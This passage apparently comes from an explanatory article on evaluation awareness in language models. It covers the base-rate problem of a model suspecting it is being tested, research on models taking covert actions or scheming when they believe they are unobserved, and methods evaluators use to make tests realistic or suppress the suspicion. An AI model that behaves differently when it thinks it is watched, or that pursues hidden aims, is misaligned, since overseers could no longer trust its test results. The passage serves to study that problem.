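A model judging whether it is being tested faces the same base-rate problem as any other judge. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, and the model suspected 26% of tests and 1% of real conversations, only about one suspicion in 40 would be correct. A model that acted recklessly whenever it suspected a test would mostly do so with real people.

### Does suspicion change what a model does?

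Doctors may take more care when they know a patient is an actor, but the evidence that models behave differently when they know they are being tested is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reviews several experiments. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) adjusted models' internal awareness of tests and found that this changed safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing thoughts about testing in models' written reasoning changed how often the models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on open reasoning models and found small effects at most.

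A model that recognizes a test may still behave as it would have otherwise, so these findings don't justify assuming that every good test result is a performance. But they also rule out a standard correction for every model. An evaluator has to measure the effect in the model being tested.

Training can make a model's behavior in tests harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* describes work by OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. After the training, models took fewer covert actions but also became more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from the models recognizing the tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a model was misaligned because the model so often mentioned being tested.

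Evaluators can make tests more realistic, just as medical researchers rehearse actors and create fake medical records for them. Evaluators can then check whether the model's internal activity shows fewer signs that it represents the situation as a possible test. This is better evidence that the changes worked than a clinic manager's report that nobody noticed the actors.

Another approach is to suppress the suspicion. Hua and colleagues did this by altering the internal activity of the model they had trained to use type hints only in tests. It then behaved more as it did in ordinary use. The researchers knew what that behaviour should look like because they had planted the habit. With a released model, an evaluator would have to check that the alteration hadn't introduced new behaviour. When the AuditBench agent pushed models towards honesty, for example, they confessed to things they hadn't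 done.
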